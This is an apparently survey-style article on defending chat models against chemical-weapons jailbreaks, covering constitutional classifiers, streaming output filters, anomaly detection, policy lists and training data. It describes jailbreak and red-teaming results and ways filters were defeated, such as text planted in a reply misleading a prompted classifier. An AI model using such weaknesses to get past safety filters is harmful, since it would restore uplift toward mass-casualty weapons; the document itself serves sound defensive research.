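# Anomaly Detection and Output Filtering as Defences Against Jailbreaks in Dangerous Chemistry

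## The threat, and the parts of a safeguard

A large language model is a program that answers a prompt by writing text a fragment at a time. The most capable models can answer hard chemistry questions, and the companies that offer them to the public train them to refuse requests for help with chemical weapons. That training sometimes fails, so the companies also put other software around the model. Output filtering checks a model's reply before or while the user reads it. Anomaly detection models ordinary use and flags whatever departs from it. Both are safeguards, as are prompt filters, account monitoring and the refusal training itself.

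### Jailbreaks, and why refusal training has not been enough

A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. Refusal training rewards the model for declining examples of harmful requests. It does not remove the model's knowledge of chemistry, and the model refuses less reliably when requests look unlike the examples.

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic measured how well refusal training blocks jailbreaks on its own. They built a test set of 5,681 jailbreak attempts aimed at ten questions related to chemical weapons, and discarded any that failed even against a helpful-only model, one trained to help without refusing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of the attempts with refusal training alone, and 95% when classifiers also screened its prompts and replies.

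A second comparison in the same paper used prompts from red teaming, in which people are paid or invited to attack a defence to find its weaknesses. The helpful-only model gave a harmful reply to about 16% of the sampled prompts and the refusal-trained model to about 14%. A filter on prompts cut the figure to 2%, and filters on both prompts and replies cut it to 0.5%. The 16% looks surprisingly low for a model that refuses nothing. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the attackers had distorted their questions so much that even a willing model no longer answered the original ones. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to refusal training, because people wrote these prompts to attack a model that already had it. Both results come from a developer testing its own product, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

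Refusal does not look much stronger in other developers' models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) compared many models on chemical safety benchmarks and reports that most of them failed to refuse dangerous questions properly.

### Who gains from a jailbreak

Uplift is how much a model's help increases what a person can do. An experienced chemist who uses a model to look up a fact gains almost none. Defenders worry most about people who intend harm but lack the training to cause it.

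Sharma and colleagues describe what such a person would need from a model. Non-experts usually cannot check a scientific claim, so the answers must be reliably correct. A complex process raises many questions, and the model must help with the vast majority of them. The answers must also be detailed and specific, because general knowledge is not enough to complete a technical procedure. A jailbreak that works only once, on a single question, meets none of these conditions.

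This is why attention concentrates on universal jailbreaks, which are single prompting strategies that work on the great majority of harmful questions in a domain. Someone who has one effectively has the model without its safeguards. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the testing nonprofit FAR.AI counts an attack as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

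A simple calculation shows why breadth matters so much. Sharma and colleagues, only as an illustration of their filters' effect, model making a weapon as N sequential steps and give the attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each one, with only partial information otherwise. The chance of detailed answers to every step is then 0.6 to the power N, which is about 0.6% for ten steps and 0.004% for twenty. The model assumes that the steps are equally hard and independent. Independence is doubtful, because an attacker can try again and a strategy that works on one question tends to work on similar ones. A universal jailbreak is the extreme case, in which the steps succeed together and adding more of them no longer reduces the attacker's chance of success.

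This threat model leaves out the trained person who is stuck on a single step and might need only one good answer. *Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap by Fine-Tuning a Reasoning-Enhanced LLM for Chemical Synthesis* (2025) argues that people with enough expertise to misuse a chemistry model like the one it presents would probably already have the knowledge from traditional sources. That argument is persuasive for textbook knowledge but less so for troubleshooting, which means working out what went wrong in a particular case.

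How much uplift current models give in chemistry is uncertain, and much of the evidence concerns knowledge. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that models now outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology; the experts scored 48% on the chemistry set. But a higher score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous chemical knowledge does not by itself demonstrate any capability to make or use a weapon, as *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes. The closest evidence to a direct measurement comes from biology. AISI found that non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol, compared with a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), though writing a protocol is not the same as carrying it out. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety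 Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* reports that an international panel also sees substantial uncertainty about the real-world risk, because producing such weapons is hard in practice.

*International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Zeng and Zhu, 2025) records that three leading AI developers strengthened their safeguards because their tests could not rule out that new models might help someone create biological weapons. The case for filters in chemistry is also precautionary, but it rests on less evidence.

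### What makes chemistry a special case

Most of the chemistry a weapon-maker would need is public, and most of it has lawful uses. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that many of the precursor chemicals and production facilities associated with chemical weapons, and much of the equipment, have legitimate civilian applications. A filter that blocked the whole subject would therefore block pharmacists, teachers, pesticide regulators and emergency planners. To avoid this, a filter has to distinguish between purposes and levels of detail within the subject.

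Developers deciding what to block in chemistry can start from a treaty's list of substances, which few other fields of misuse have. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons, and its Annex on Chemicals lists, in three schedules, the substances that governments must declare and inspectors must monitor.

A safeguard cannot rely only on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, its lists of controlled chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the treaty, asked a working group of 15 experts to spend 2025 studying artificial intelligence. Their report, the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warns that thousands of potential relatives of known agents may be about as lethal and still fall outside current controls, and that planning software could reveal routes that avoid the scheduled precursors. The Convention's ban is wider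 than its schedules because it depends on what a toxic chemical is for. The chemical classifier in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies a similar principle. It flags hostile use and actionable guidance, and passes chemistry that clearly serves a permitted purpose such as medicine, industry or defence.

The OPCW group's assessment of the danger is measured. Illicit synthesis of highly toxic chemicals has historically been hard because it requires tacit knowledge gained by troubleshooting and scaling up real reactions, as well as precursors, equipment and supply chains. The group finds that AI tools can now lower the knowledge barrier by helping to plan a synthesis. It expects automated laboratories that customers operate remotely to further reduce the need for hands-on skill, though these laboratories remain most common in advanced research. Hotchkiss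 and Mousannif (2026), in *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, presented the group's conclusion as "Significant opportunity, with managed risk".

That assessment drew on published literature and 26 presentations, and did not measure uplift itself. Much of it concerns specialised design and planning software, and chat models are one item among several. In its best-known example, researchers set a drug-discovery model to seek toxicity and obtained tens of thousands of molecules with very high predicted toxicity. Nobody had to make or test the molecules to get these predictions. Only part of the assessment is useful for defending a chat model. A text filter can maintain only the information barrier, and the OPCW report lists technical filters beside checks on users' identity and tests of models before release. The OPCW has no mandate to govern misuse of AI, so it can recommend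 these measures to companies but cannot impose them.

### One harmless question through a guarded system

Suppose a school laboratory technician asks a chat assistant how to label and store waste solvents until a contractor collects them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic designed for production use, and the question would pass through it roughly as follows.

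The prompt goes to the guarded model, the language model that the filters protect. As the model processes the text, it computes large arrays of numbers called its internal activations. A probe, which is a small linear classifier, converts those activations into a score for how likely the exchange is to be harmful. The model already computes the activations, so the probe adds very little computation.

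The system compares the score with a threshold, the value above which a classifier blocks or escalates an exchange. A question about storing toxic waste might well score higher than one about a poem. If its score exceeds the threshold at this stage, the technician sees no refusal, because the first screen only passes the exchange to a second one that uses more computation. This arrangement is called a cascade. In an earlier version, which used a small language model as the first screen, about a tenth of all traffic went on to the second stage.

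At the second stage, the system combines the probe's score with that of an exchange classifier, a separate language model that scores the reply together with the prompt that led to it. Its developers trained it on examples generated from a constitution, a written list of blocked and allowed content. The classifier keeps scoring while the guarded model writes, and if the combined score crosses the second threshold, the system stops the reply partway through. Advice on labels and ventilated cabinets keeps the score below that threshold, so the technician receives the full reply.

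In the older design of Sharma and colleagues, an input classifier scored the prompt, and an output classifier scored the reply token by token without seeing the prompt (a token is a word or a piece of one). Either classifier could trigger a block. This design could miss replies that look harmless until they are read with their prompts, and the exchange classifier fixes this by reading the two together.

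### Counting the errors

If the system had cut the technician off, that would have been a false positive, meaning a harmless exchange that the filter blocks. A true positive is a harmful exchange that it blocks. The false-positive rate is the share of all harmless exchanges that the filter blocks, and the true-positive rate is the share of all harmful ones. Lowering a threshold raises both rates, so a figure for one means little without the other. The prototype that Sharma and colleagues gave to red teamers, which prioritised robustness, refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Their later chemical-weapons filter, which had better training and recalibrated thresholds, added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. Cunningham and colleagues report flagging 0.05% of production traffic.

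Even at a rate that low, a block is weak evidence that the person behind it meant harm. Suppose that ten of a million exchanges are real attempts to get help with a weapon. A filter that catches all ten, with a false-positive rate of 0.05%, also blocks about 500 harmless exchanges.

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that yield a reply graded as harmful. It measures the whole system, since an attempt can fail because the model refuses, a filter blocks it, or the answer is too vague to be useful. It also depends on the grader. In rubric grading, the usual method in this work, the grader scores a reply by how many key points of an unprotected model's reply it contains. Sharma and colleagues paid red teamers for replies that reached half the score of an average unprotected reply. In their automated chemistry tests, an attack succeeded if the reply covered a quarter of the topics,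 including at least two distinct harmful ones. Success rates from the two exercises are therefore on different scales, though they appear in the same paper.

### Known harm and unusual use

The classifiers in the technician's path are all built to detect known harm. Their developers decide what counts as dangerous, produce examples of it, and train a model to tell those examples from harmless ones. An anomaly detector does not need an example of the attack. Its developers give it a description of normal use, and it flags whatever does not fit.

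Chemical detection instruments often identify a substance by comparing its spectrum with a library of known ones. According to the OPCW report, traditional analysis reaches a dead end when nothing in the library matches. A trained classifier generalises better than a lookup table, but it has a similar weakness, since it performs worst on material unlike anything in its training data. An anomaly detector ought to be most useful on such material.

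Anomaly detection makes errors because it measures how unusual a request is, which is different from how harmful it is. It may flag a specialist's innocent question for its rare notation and miss a plainly worded request for something dangerous because it statistically resembles many other chemistry questions. The OPCW group's proposed indicators of misuse cover both known harm (requests involving scheduled chemicals without a legitimate purpose) and departures from the norm ("unusual query patterns" on synthesis platforms). Departures from the norm justify a closer look but are a poor reason to refuse a request.

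Using both makes most sense if they fail on different cases. The OPCW report makes this argument for physical sensors, since instruments that measure unrelated properties of a substance seldom raise the same false alarm. By the same reasoning, two filters that each miss 5% of attacks, independently of each other, would together miss 0.25%. Text filters are unlikely to do so well because they read the same words, and an attack that disguises those words may defeat both. However, Cunningham and colleagues found that probes and external classifiers pick up partly complementary signals, and that combining them can be more robust than using either alone. Developers have to measure how far that holds for their own pair of filters.

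## Writing down which chemistry to block and which to allow

A developer has to decide what a filter should block before training it. The trained classifier reproduces that decision, including any mistakes. If the written policy treats a pesticide regulator's question as dangerous, for example, more training will only make the classifier block it more reliably.

The constitution that Sharma and colleagues published for chemical weapons is a policy of this kind, written as rules in ordinary language. The developers give the rules to a helpful-only model, which writes questions across all the categories, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. When a new threat appears or a rule proves wrong, they edit the text and generate the data again. Outsiders can also read the rules to see what the classifier is supposed to block, though only testing can show what it actually blocks. Other researchers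 can reuse the rules too. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) uses the harmful half almost word for word as a policy for training monitors, which are models that flag conversations.

### What stands on each side of the line

Four of the harmful headings cover the stages of making and using a weapon: acquisition, production, formulation and delivery. They apply to any conversation about a chemical on Schedule 1, the Chemical Weapons Convention's strictest list, which covers substances with few or no peaceful uses. A fifth heading, evasion of controls such as export rules and supplier screening, also covers Schedule 2. Because the policy relies on these lists, its wording doesn't cover toxic chemicals outside the schedules. Developers can close that gap by adding the Convention's own test of a chemical's intended purpose. Sharma and colleagues offer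 this constitution only as an example and used a different one in their red-teaming programme.

The harmless half is much longer and has three groups. The first is harmless chemistry, which includes cooking, cleaning products, school experiments, wastewater treatment, metallurgy and laboratory safety. This group also includes very basic or vague information about chemical weapons. The second is harmful non-chemistry, such as hacking, fraud and forgery. The third is harmless non-chemistry, such as gardening advice and essay writing.

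The "harmless" label on hacking means only that this particular filter should ignore it, because its developers trained it only for chemical weapons. Without such examples, a classifier might learn to react to anything that sounds criminal. Some entries repeat the vocabulary of the harmful headings without the chemistry. The second group includes evading controls on plants and animals, and the third includes scaling up agriculture and developing release systems for a computer program. Sharma and colleagues do not explain why, but including these entries probably stops the classifier from treating "scaling up" or "release" as evidence of a weapon.

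The list of harmless chemistry has less on the questions that working chemists ask, as most of its entries are at the level of a household, a school or a general explanation. The finished classifiers wrongly blocked difficult, specialist chemistry questions far more often than easier ones. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the classifiers' limited understanding, since larger versions did better. Gaps in the list may be a second cause, and they would be easier to fix.

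Filling the gaps takes some care, however. The developers tried adding "benign" examples from automated red teaming, but left them out because they were so close to the harmful categories that they made the training data noisier. Entries for professional chemistry have to be specialised but still clearly harmless, so somebody with chemical training should write them.

### Why a list of harmless topics helped to catch attacks

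To measure how much the harmless half contributed, Sharma and colleagues retrained their classifiers without the data generated from it. They kept a fixed pool of ordinary harmless prompts and replies, so the training data still included plenty of innocent text. Including the harmless-list data improved robustness by over 40%, a surprisingly large effect for data meant to teach the classifiers what to allow.

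This happens because developers set the threshold to catch as many attacks as possible while keeping false positives on harmless traffic under a fixed limit. Suppose a developer will accept five false positives in every 1,000 harmless exchanges, and the classifier scores each exchange between 0 and 1. If the classifier has never learned that swimming-pool maintenance is harmless, it might give twenty pool questions out of those 1,000 exchanges a score of 0.9. The threshold then has to rise above 0.9, and an attack that scores 0.8 gets through. With plenty of household chemistry in the training data, the pool questions might drop to 0.3. The developer can then lower the threshold to, say, 0.5, and the filter catches the same attack, which still scores 0.8.

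In a second experiment, the researchers removed one of the three harmless groups at a time. Every removal made the input and output classifiers worse, especially the output classifier, and the group that mattered most differed between the two. This supports keeping the entries unrelated to chemistry, which a developer in a hurry would probably cut first.

The 40% figure comes from one company's classifiers in one domain, so it may not hold elsewhere. It also depends on how well the fixed pool already covered harmless chemistry, so a developer whose ordinary data include a lot of chemistry would probably gain less.

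Developers can use the same reasoning to maintain the policy. They collect the harmless topics that the current classifier wrongly blocks, add them to the list, generate new data and retrain. Sharma and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that this loop reduced false positives. A chemist's complaint about a blocked question helps developers find a missing entry.

### Substances, topics and purposes

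The simplest alternative to a constitution is a list of forbidden substances. *ChemCrow* (2023), an early system that connected a language model to chemistry software, used such lists. Whenever a user requested a synthesis, it checked the molecule's registry number, a unique identifier for a chemical, against the Convention's schedules and an export-control list, and stopped if it found a match. This kind of check is fast and predictable, and the developer can tell a user exactly which rule applied.

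Matching text against a list is difficult. Stimson Center's *The Nonproliferation Cheminformatics Compliance Tool (NCCT) Proof-of-Concept* (2023) describes the problems customs officers have with it. One chemical may have a dozen names, and variants of a molecule, such as its salts, have their own registry numbers. Several international lists overlap without agreeing. Some entries cover a whole family of chemicals that share a common core, including members that nobody has made yet. In the *generic definitions case study* from the software vendor Certara, a single legal definition of a controlled family covers about 5 trillion theoretical variations, too many to list individually. Lists also take time to update. Costanzi Research's *cwc schedules* records that the Convention's member states agreed in November 2019 to add previously unscheduled chemicals to Schedule 1, with the change due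 to take effect the following June.

Cheminformatics software, which handles molecular structures as data, can solve part of this problem. *Leveraging Cheminformatics to Bolster the Control of Chemical Warfare Agents* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2020) summarises a 2020 article in which Costanzi, Koblentz and a colleague proposed such a tool for control lists. The prototype that followed converts a name or registry number into a structure, standardises the structure, and compares it with a database covering eight control lists. The database stores families of chemicals as patterns, so a new member can match without its own entry.

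In 2022 tests, the prototype worked "under the right circumstances", according to the Stimson Center. Testers had to look up some chemicals in outside databases first, and the software could not pick chemical names out of a customs form. Commercial tools also exist. Certara's *Compliance Checker Product Literature* (2025), which is a vendor description rather than an independent test, advertises screening of structures against controlled-substance rules, including those for chemical warfare agents, and a similarity search for close relatives.

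To use such a tool in a chat filter, a developer would need another component to find the chemical names in a conversation. Even then, the tool could only check whether a substance is on a list. It would treat a museum caption and a question about production alike if both named the same agent, and it would have nothing to look up in a conversation that named no substance.

Topic rules like those in the constitution work better on that second kind of conversation, because a classifier can recognise a discussion of production without a name to match. They work poorly on the museum caption, because histories, court judgments and inspection reports also discuss production, and a rule against the topic does not separate them from instructions.

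A third approach is to judge a conversation by its purpose and by how much usable detail it contains. The classifier prompt in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* does this, and its permitted purposes include regulatory and historical work. Under this prompt, presenting a request as hypothetical or as research does not excuse content that would enable a real attack. Of the three approaches, this one relies most on the classifier's judgement, and a developer will find it harder to predict or audit than a lookup.

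Developers can combine the three approaches, and probably should. *Controlling risks of AI in chemical science with agents* (2023) describes SciGuard, a system that combined written principles, worked examples used as precedents, and lookups in PubChem, a public chemical database that recognises synonyms and structures. In a current filter, a structure check could tell the classifier which substance is under discussion, and topic headings could ensure that the training data cover the whole subject. The decision to block would then depend on purpose and detail. Developers would have to test whether the combination works better than judging purpose alone.

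### Three harmless questions near the line

A safety officer at a factory that stores a toxic industrial chemical from one of the Convention's schedules might ask which alarms to install and what protective equipment a repair crew needs. A substance list would block the question if the officer named the chemical. The published constitution would probably allow it, since its first four headings concern only Schedule 1 and its harmless list includes safe handling and laboratory safety. A judgement of purpose would also allow it, because the work is industrial and defensive.

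The case is harder if the officer asks how a leak would spread, because that part of emergency planning overlaps with the delivery heading. A sensible policy would let the model explain warning, shelter and evacuation, but refer requests for detailed modelling to the site's emergency planners. Writing this rule down in advance is better than relying on however the classifier happens to handle such requests.

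A historian asks why a government built up a chemical arsenal during the Cold War, who worked in the factories, and how inspectors later verified its destruction. A literal reading of the constitution would block the question, because the agents are on Schedule 1 and the conversation is about production. The harmless list only partly covers the question, because a serious history is neither basic nor vague. The purpose test works better because it allows dates, decisions, casualties and diplomacy, but would still stop a reply that turned into a usable account of the manufacturing process. The historian loses little, since few historical arguments depend on that kind of detail.

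The third case is a pharmacology student revising for an exam, who asks how a class of poisons affects the body and why the standard antidotes work. Doctors and paramedics need the same knowledge. The constitution's headings do not cover this question, but its list of harmless chemistry includes only school-level laboratory work, so a classifier trained on it may wrongly flag university-level vocabulary. Adding toxicology and emergency medicine to that list would help.

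The student's mention of the exam should make little difference. Anybody can claim to be a student, and a policy that gave weight to the claim would mostly encourage people to make it. The classifier can judge purpose more safely from the content, because an explanation of symptoms and treatment suits a medical purpose whoever asks for it. The policy handles all three cases best when it specifies the level of detail it allows as well as the subject.

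### Taking advice from a government without learning its secrets

Some of the knowledge needed to decide what to block and what to allow is classified, so a company may not know which details matter most to a weapon programme, and the officials who do know cannot simply tell it. Anthropic worked on this problem for nuclear weapons with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear arsenal.

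Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the partnership began in April 2024, when NNSA staff started red teaming a Claude model in what Anthropic believed was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment. After a year of testing, the agency gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, which are signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Officials wrote the list at a classification level that let them share it while keeping the reasons behind it secret.

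Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. To test it, the company generated hundreds of artificial prompts from examples the NNSA had supplied, ran them through the classifier, and sent back the results. The NNSA checked whether the scores matched the right labels, and the two repeated the process. Because the prompts were artificial, the company did not have to hand over users' conversations and the agency did not have to reveal classified material.

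In the preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that nearly three quarters of the prompts were harmful, whereas Anthropic describes nuclear conversations of any kind as rare in real use. The number of harmless prompts was therefore modest. If there were a hundred, flagging none of them would still be compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3%.

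Anthropic deployed the classifier as an experiment on a share of its traffic, to monitor for misuse. Real traffic did prove harder to classify. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing the headlines. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's red teamers, who did not know it was running.

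Political support for an arrangement like this can disappear quickly. In March 2026, the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). A company can keep using indicators it already holds, but it needs the agency's continued help to update them.

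Anthropic presents the partnership as a model for other areas of national security. The nearest equivalent in chemistry is still a proposal. The OPCW working group recommended that the organisation develop a list of indicators of AI misuse, possibly through workshops with experts from member states, and update it as the technology changes. The list would go to national authorities, not directly to AI companies. Several of the suggested indicators, such as using anonymous connections for sensitive queries, concern a user's behaviour rather than the content of a reply. A separate recommendation, that the OPCW build partnerships with AI developers, could eventually link the list to those developers.

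Companies are also hiring their own specialists. Mediafax's *Anthropic caută un expert în arme pentru a opri „utilizarea abuzivă catastrofală”*, a Romanian news report based on the BBC's, describes an Anthropic advertisement for someone with at least five years' experience in defence against chemical weapons or explosives, and a similar post at OpenAI. It also says some experts worry about giving AI tools any information on weapons, even with instructions not to use it. An in-house expert can improve a constitution considerably, particularly since the Convention's schedules are public, but cannot supply current intelligence about what hostile groups are trying to do.

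### Whether biology can stand in for chemistry

Much of the work on AI and weapons has focused on pandemics. Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, argue that this leaves a gap in defences against chemical weapons. Making and using a chemical weapon involves different technical steps from engineering a virus, so pandemic tests are a poor measure of whether a model could help with a chemical attack. They point out that some companies publish their pandemic tests but give no details about their chemical ones. They attribute this partly to the companies' lack of classified data, and they call for separate chemical tests and for partnerships that combine government intelligence with companies' knowledge of their own systems.

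A company with limited staff has grounds to start with pandemics, because a transmissible virus could kill far more people than a chemical release. Hersman and Nelson concede that the attention to pandemics is good in itself, but they argue that somebody who explores a chemical attack today may be rehearsing for a biological one, and that a system tuned only to the worst case would miss the warning. That is plausible, but their essay gives no evidence of how often it happens.

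Their criticism applies more to tests of dangerous capability than to filters. Sharma and colleagues wrote their published constitution specifically for chemical weapons and used it to show that the same training method could move from one set of harms to another once they replaced the policy. A company that has built a filter for biology can therefore reuse most of its software for chemistry, but it needs new headings, harmless examples and test questions.

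## Training classifiers that screen prompts and replies

To block prompts and replies that violate a written policy, a classifier must first learn to apply it. Developers usually fine-tune an existing language model, which means training it further on labelled examples. They did this first for general moderation and only later built filters for a single dangerous subject.

### From general moderation to one subject

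Meta's Llama Guard (2023) set the pattern for open guard models, which are safety classifiers that anyone can download and run. According to *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings* (2024), Meta trained it on about 14,000 examples to sort unsafe text into six categories. None was specifically for chemical weapons, and the closest covered guns and illegal weapons. Later guards were trained on far more data. *TRACE* (2026), for example, lists 1.19 million training examples for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. The larger dataset may not contain much more chemistry, because a general guard also has to cover harassment, self-harm, fraud and many other subjects.

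Broad categories can also prevent a developer from screening for chemical weapons more strictly than for other harms in the same category. The small classifier in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) puts instructions for violent acts, conventional weapons and chemical weapons into a single class of physical harm. Each class has one threshold, so a stricter threshold for chemical weapons would apply to the rest of the class too.

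Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, tested whether defence gets easier when there is only one thing to prevent. They chose help with making a bomb, and treated a reply as harmful only if it gave usable detail well beyond an encyclopedia article. People graded the replies, because an automatic grader could itself have been used as a filter and would have scored perfectly by definition. The researchers lowered each classifier's threshold until it caught every successful jailbreak, and counted it as a failure if it then refused more than 5% of ordinary requests. All five existing classifiers failed against at least one kind of attack, as did refusal training and extra training on known attacks.

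The attackers in this study had an advantage over ordinary users because they could read the instructions given to the model and to the classifiers. A large general-purpose model following written instructions recognised some harmful replies that smaller, fine-tuned classifiers missed, but text planted in a reply could mislead it about what it was supposed to judge.

Wang and colleagues fixed that weakness in their own classifier, which read the prompt and reply together. They enclosed the conversation in random markers, made the classifier work through a checklist, and treated any verdict in an unexpected format as a sign of harm. Volunteers on a public website found six working attacks in more than 3,000 attempts, and the researchers used the successful attacks to improve the classifier's instructions. Of 321 known jailbreaks, one still defeated the classifier consistently. The classifier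 answered only yes or no, so it had no threshold that could be lowered to catch more attacks.

Sharma and colleagues also began with classifiers that followed written instructions, then moved to fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning lets developers fix a weakness by adding examples of it to the training data, and a specialised model costs less to run.

### Making the training data

The data start with prompts and replies that a helpful-only model writes from the constitution. This model still sometimes refuses or goes off topic, so a second model, prompted to find accidental refusals, removes them. If they stayed in the data under the label "harmful", the classifier would learn to flag polite refusals as harmful. Sharma and colleagues call this cleaning crucial.

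The next step is augmentation, which changes the form of an example but keeps its meaning and label. The developers translate and paraphrase the text, vary the standing instructions that a company gives its model, apply known jailbreak techniques, and combine these. For example, the classifier should learn that a question about swimming-pool chemicals is still harmless after translation into Welsh. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents an open input classifier built with the constitutional method, explains that if all the examples in unusual languages are harmful, the classifier may learn to treat the language itself as a sign of attack. Its developers therefore generated both harmful and harmless examples across 46 languages.

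Automated red teaming can supply attacks that simple rewriting would not produce. A helpful-only model receives descriptions of known jailbreaks, outlines a conversation in stages, and writes out each stage, so an attack can run over many turns. At first, many of the attacks produced harmful text that did not answer the original question, and training on them made the classifiers refuse too much. Sharma and colleagues fixed this by keeping only attacks whose replies overlapped substantially with an unprotected model's answer to the same question. They also added a nearly equal number of harmless questions on the same dangerous topics, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. Together these attacks and questions made up less than 2% of the training data. This data helped the classifiers that red teamers attacked, but the developers did not use it for the chemical-weapons classifiers.

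The last part of the training data is a set of ordinary, harmless prompts and replies. Contractors supplied these, so the company did not need to train on its users' conversations.

Later work on open classifiers shows more clearly how carefully developers have to balance the two labels. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes an attempt to reduce false positives by relabelling 19,033 borderline replies as safe. The false-positive rate halved, but the share of harmful replies the classifier caught fell by 17 percentage points, because it had begun to treat whole topics as safe. The developers fixed this by pairing each safe reply with an unsafe reply to the same prompt, using similar vocabulary and length. The same language model had to write both. When different models wrote them, the classifier could apparently tell the labels apart by writing style, and it improved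 greatly on the developers' own pairs but hardly at all on public benchmarks.

If a chemistry team adds a hundred harmless questions about industrial toxicology to the training data to reduce complaints, it should also add harmful examples written in the same technical language. Otherwise the classifier may learn to treat all industrial toxicology as safe.

### Scoring the prompt

The input classifier relies on a language model's ability to predict the next token of a text. Sharma and colleagues place the whole prompt inside a template that describes the task and ends where the verdict should come, then fine-tune the model to continue with the right verdict. In use, the probability that the model assigns to the "harmful" verdict can serve as the score that the system compares with its threshold.

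The main alternative to next-token prediction is a value head, a small extra layer that converts the model's internal activations into a number. In a direct comparison, next-token prediction worked better for both input and output classifiers, with a larger advantage on inputs. The researchers suggest this is because predicting a verdict resembles the model's original training, no new parameters are added that might fit the training data too closely, and the template restates what the classifier should detect. They did not test these explanations separately.

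### Scoring a reply before it is finished

Users of a chat assistant expect to read the reply while the model writes it. A filter that waits for the last token either delays the whole reply or flags the text after the user has read it. Sharma and colleagues therefore used a value head for the output classifier, which was less accurate but made scoring at every token simpler to implement.

After each token, the value head estimates the probability that the full reply will be harmful. In training, every prefix, or opening portion, of a reply carries the label of the whole reply. Even the bland first sentence of a harmful reply is therefore labelled harmful, so the classifier learns to predict harmful content that is still to come as well as recognise what is already there.

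For a reply of n tokens, training minimises this quantity, called the loss:

L = λ · L(next token) + BCE(y, p₁) + BCE(y, p₂) + … + BCE(y, pₙ)

Here y is 1 if the full reply is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the classifier's estimates after one token, two tokens and so on. BCE is binary cross-entropy, a penalty for wrong estimates. It equals −ln(p) for a harmful reply and −ln(1 − p) for a harmless one, so it is close to zero for a confident correct estimate and very large for a confident wrong one. The first term continues the model's ordinary training in text prediction, which helps keep it from overfitting the labels, and λ sets that term's weight.

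The estimate p can be either the value head's score at the current token or the cumulative maximum, which is the highest score at any token so far. The cumulative maximum matches how the filter works in use, because the system stops the reply once a score crosses the threshold, and a lower score later cannot undo the stop.

Suppose a model answers a question about storage with the harmless words "Keep the toxic waste labelled", where each word is one token. The scores below are invented. The last two columns give the penalty at each token, first using the direct score and then using the cumulative maximum.

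| Token | Score | Highest so far | Penalty, direct score | Penalty, cumulative maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| the | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| toxic | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| waste | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 1.61 |
| labelled | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| Total | | | 2.52 | 5.16 |

With a threshold of 0.6, the filter would have cut this reply off at "toxic", although the scores for the next two words were low. The direct method treats the mistake as one bad token among five. The cumulative maximum counts it three times and doubles the total penalty, so training discourages the false alarm much more strongly.

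If the reply had been harmful but had the same scores, the cumulative maximum would have reduced the total from about 6.9 to 4.6. The filter would already have stopped the reply at the third token, so low scores on later tokens would not matter.

The drawback is that the last three penalties in the table all adjust the score of a single token, "toxic", and none adjusts the scores for "waste" or "labelled". Concentrating the corrections on one token can make training unstable. Sharma and colleagues therefore start with the direct score and shift gradually to the cumulative maximum, completing the change three quarters of the way through training. At the midpoint of the shift, the estimate for "waste" would be halfway between 0.3 and 0.8, or 0.55.

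### Labelling the place where harm begins

Lenin and colleagues instead mark the point in each unsafe reply where the harm starts, and label every token before it as safe. Their classifier learns when to stop a reply, whereas Sharma and colleagues' classifier learns to predict whether the reply will end up harmful. Predicting this can stop a harmful reply earlier, but may also cut off harmless replies that begin the same way. The two teams used different models and tests, so their results don't show which labelling is better.

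*HaloGuard 2.0* also uses a less strict stopping rule. It stops a reply if one token scores at least 0.975, or if two tokens in a row score at least 0.70. The isolated 0.8 in the example above would not trigger it. The single-token limit allows the classifier to still stop a very short harmful reply.

Its developers found a fault that ordinary benchmark scores had not revealed. The classifier reads the prompt as context, and almost 98% of the harmful replies in its first training set were harmful from the first token, so it could do well by judging the prompt and ignoring the reply. When tested on matched pairs, each with one safe and one unsafe reply to the same prompt, it judged only 13.9% correctly. They then generated more than 100,000 new replies. About half were unsafe, and half of the unsafe ones opened with safe text. They fine-tuned a copy of the classifier on these replies and averaged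 its weights with those of the original. False positives on six public benchmarks fell by 38%.

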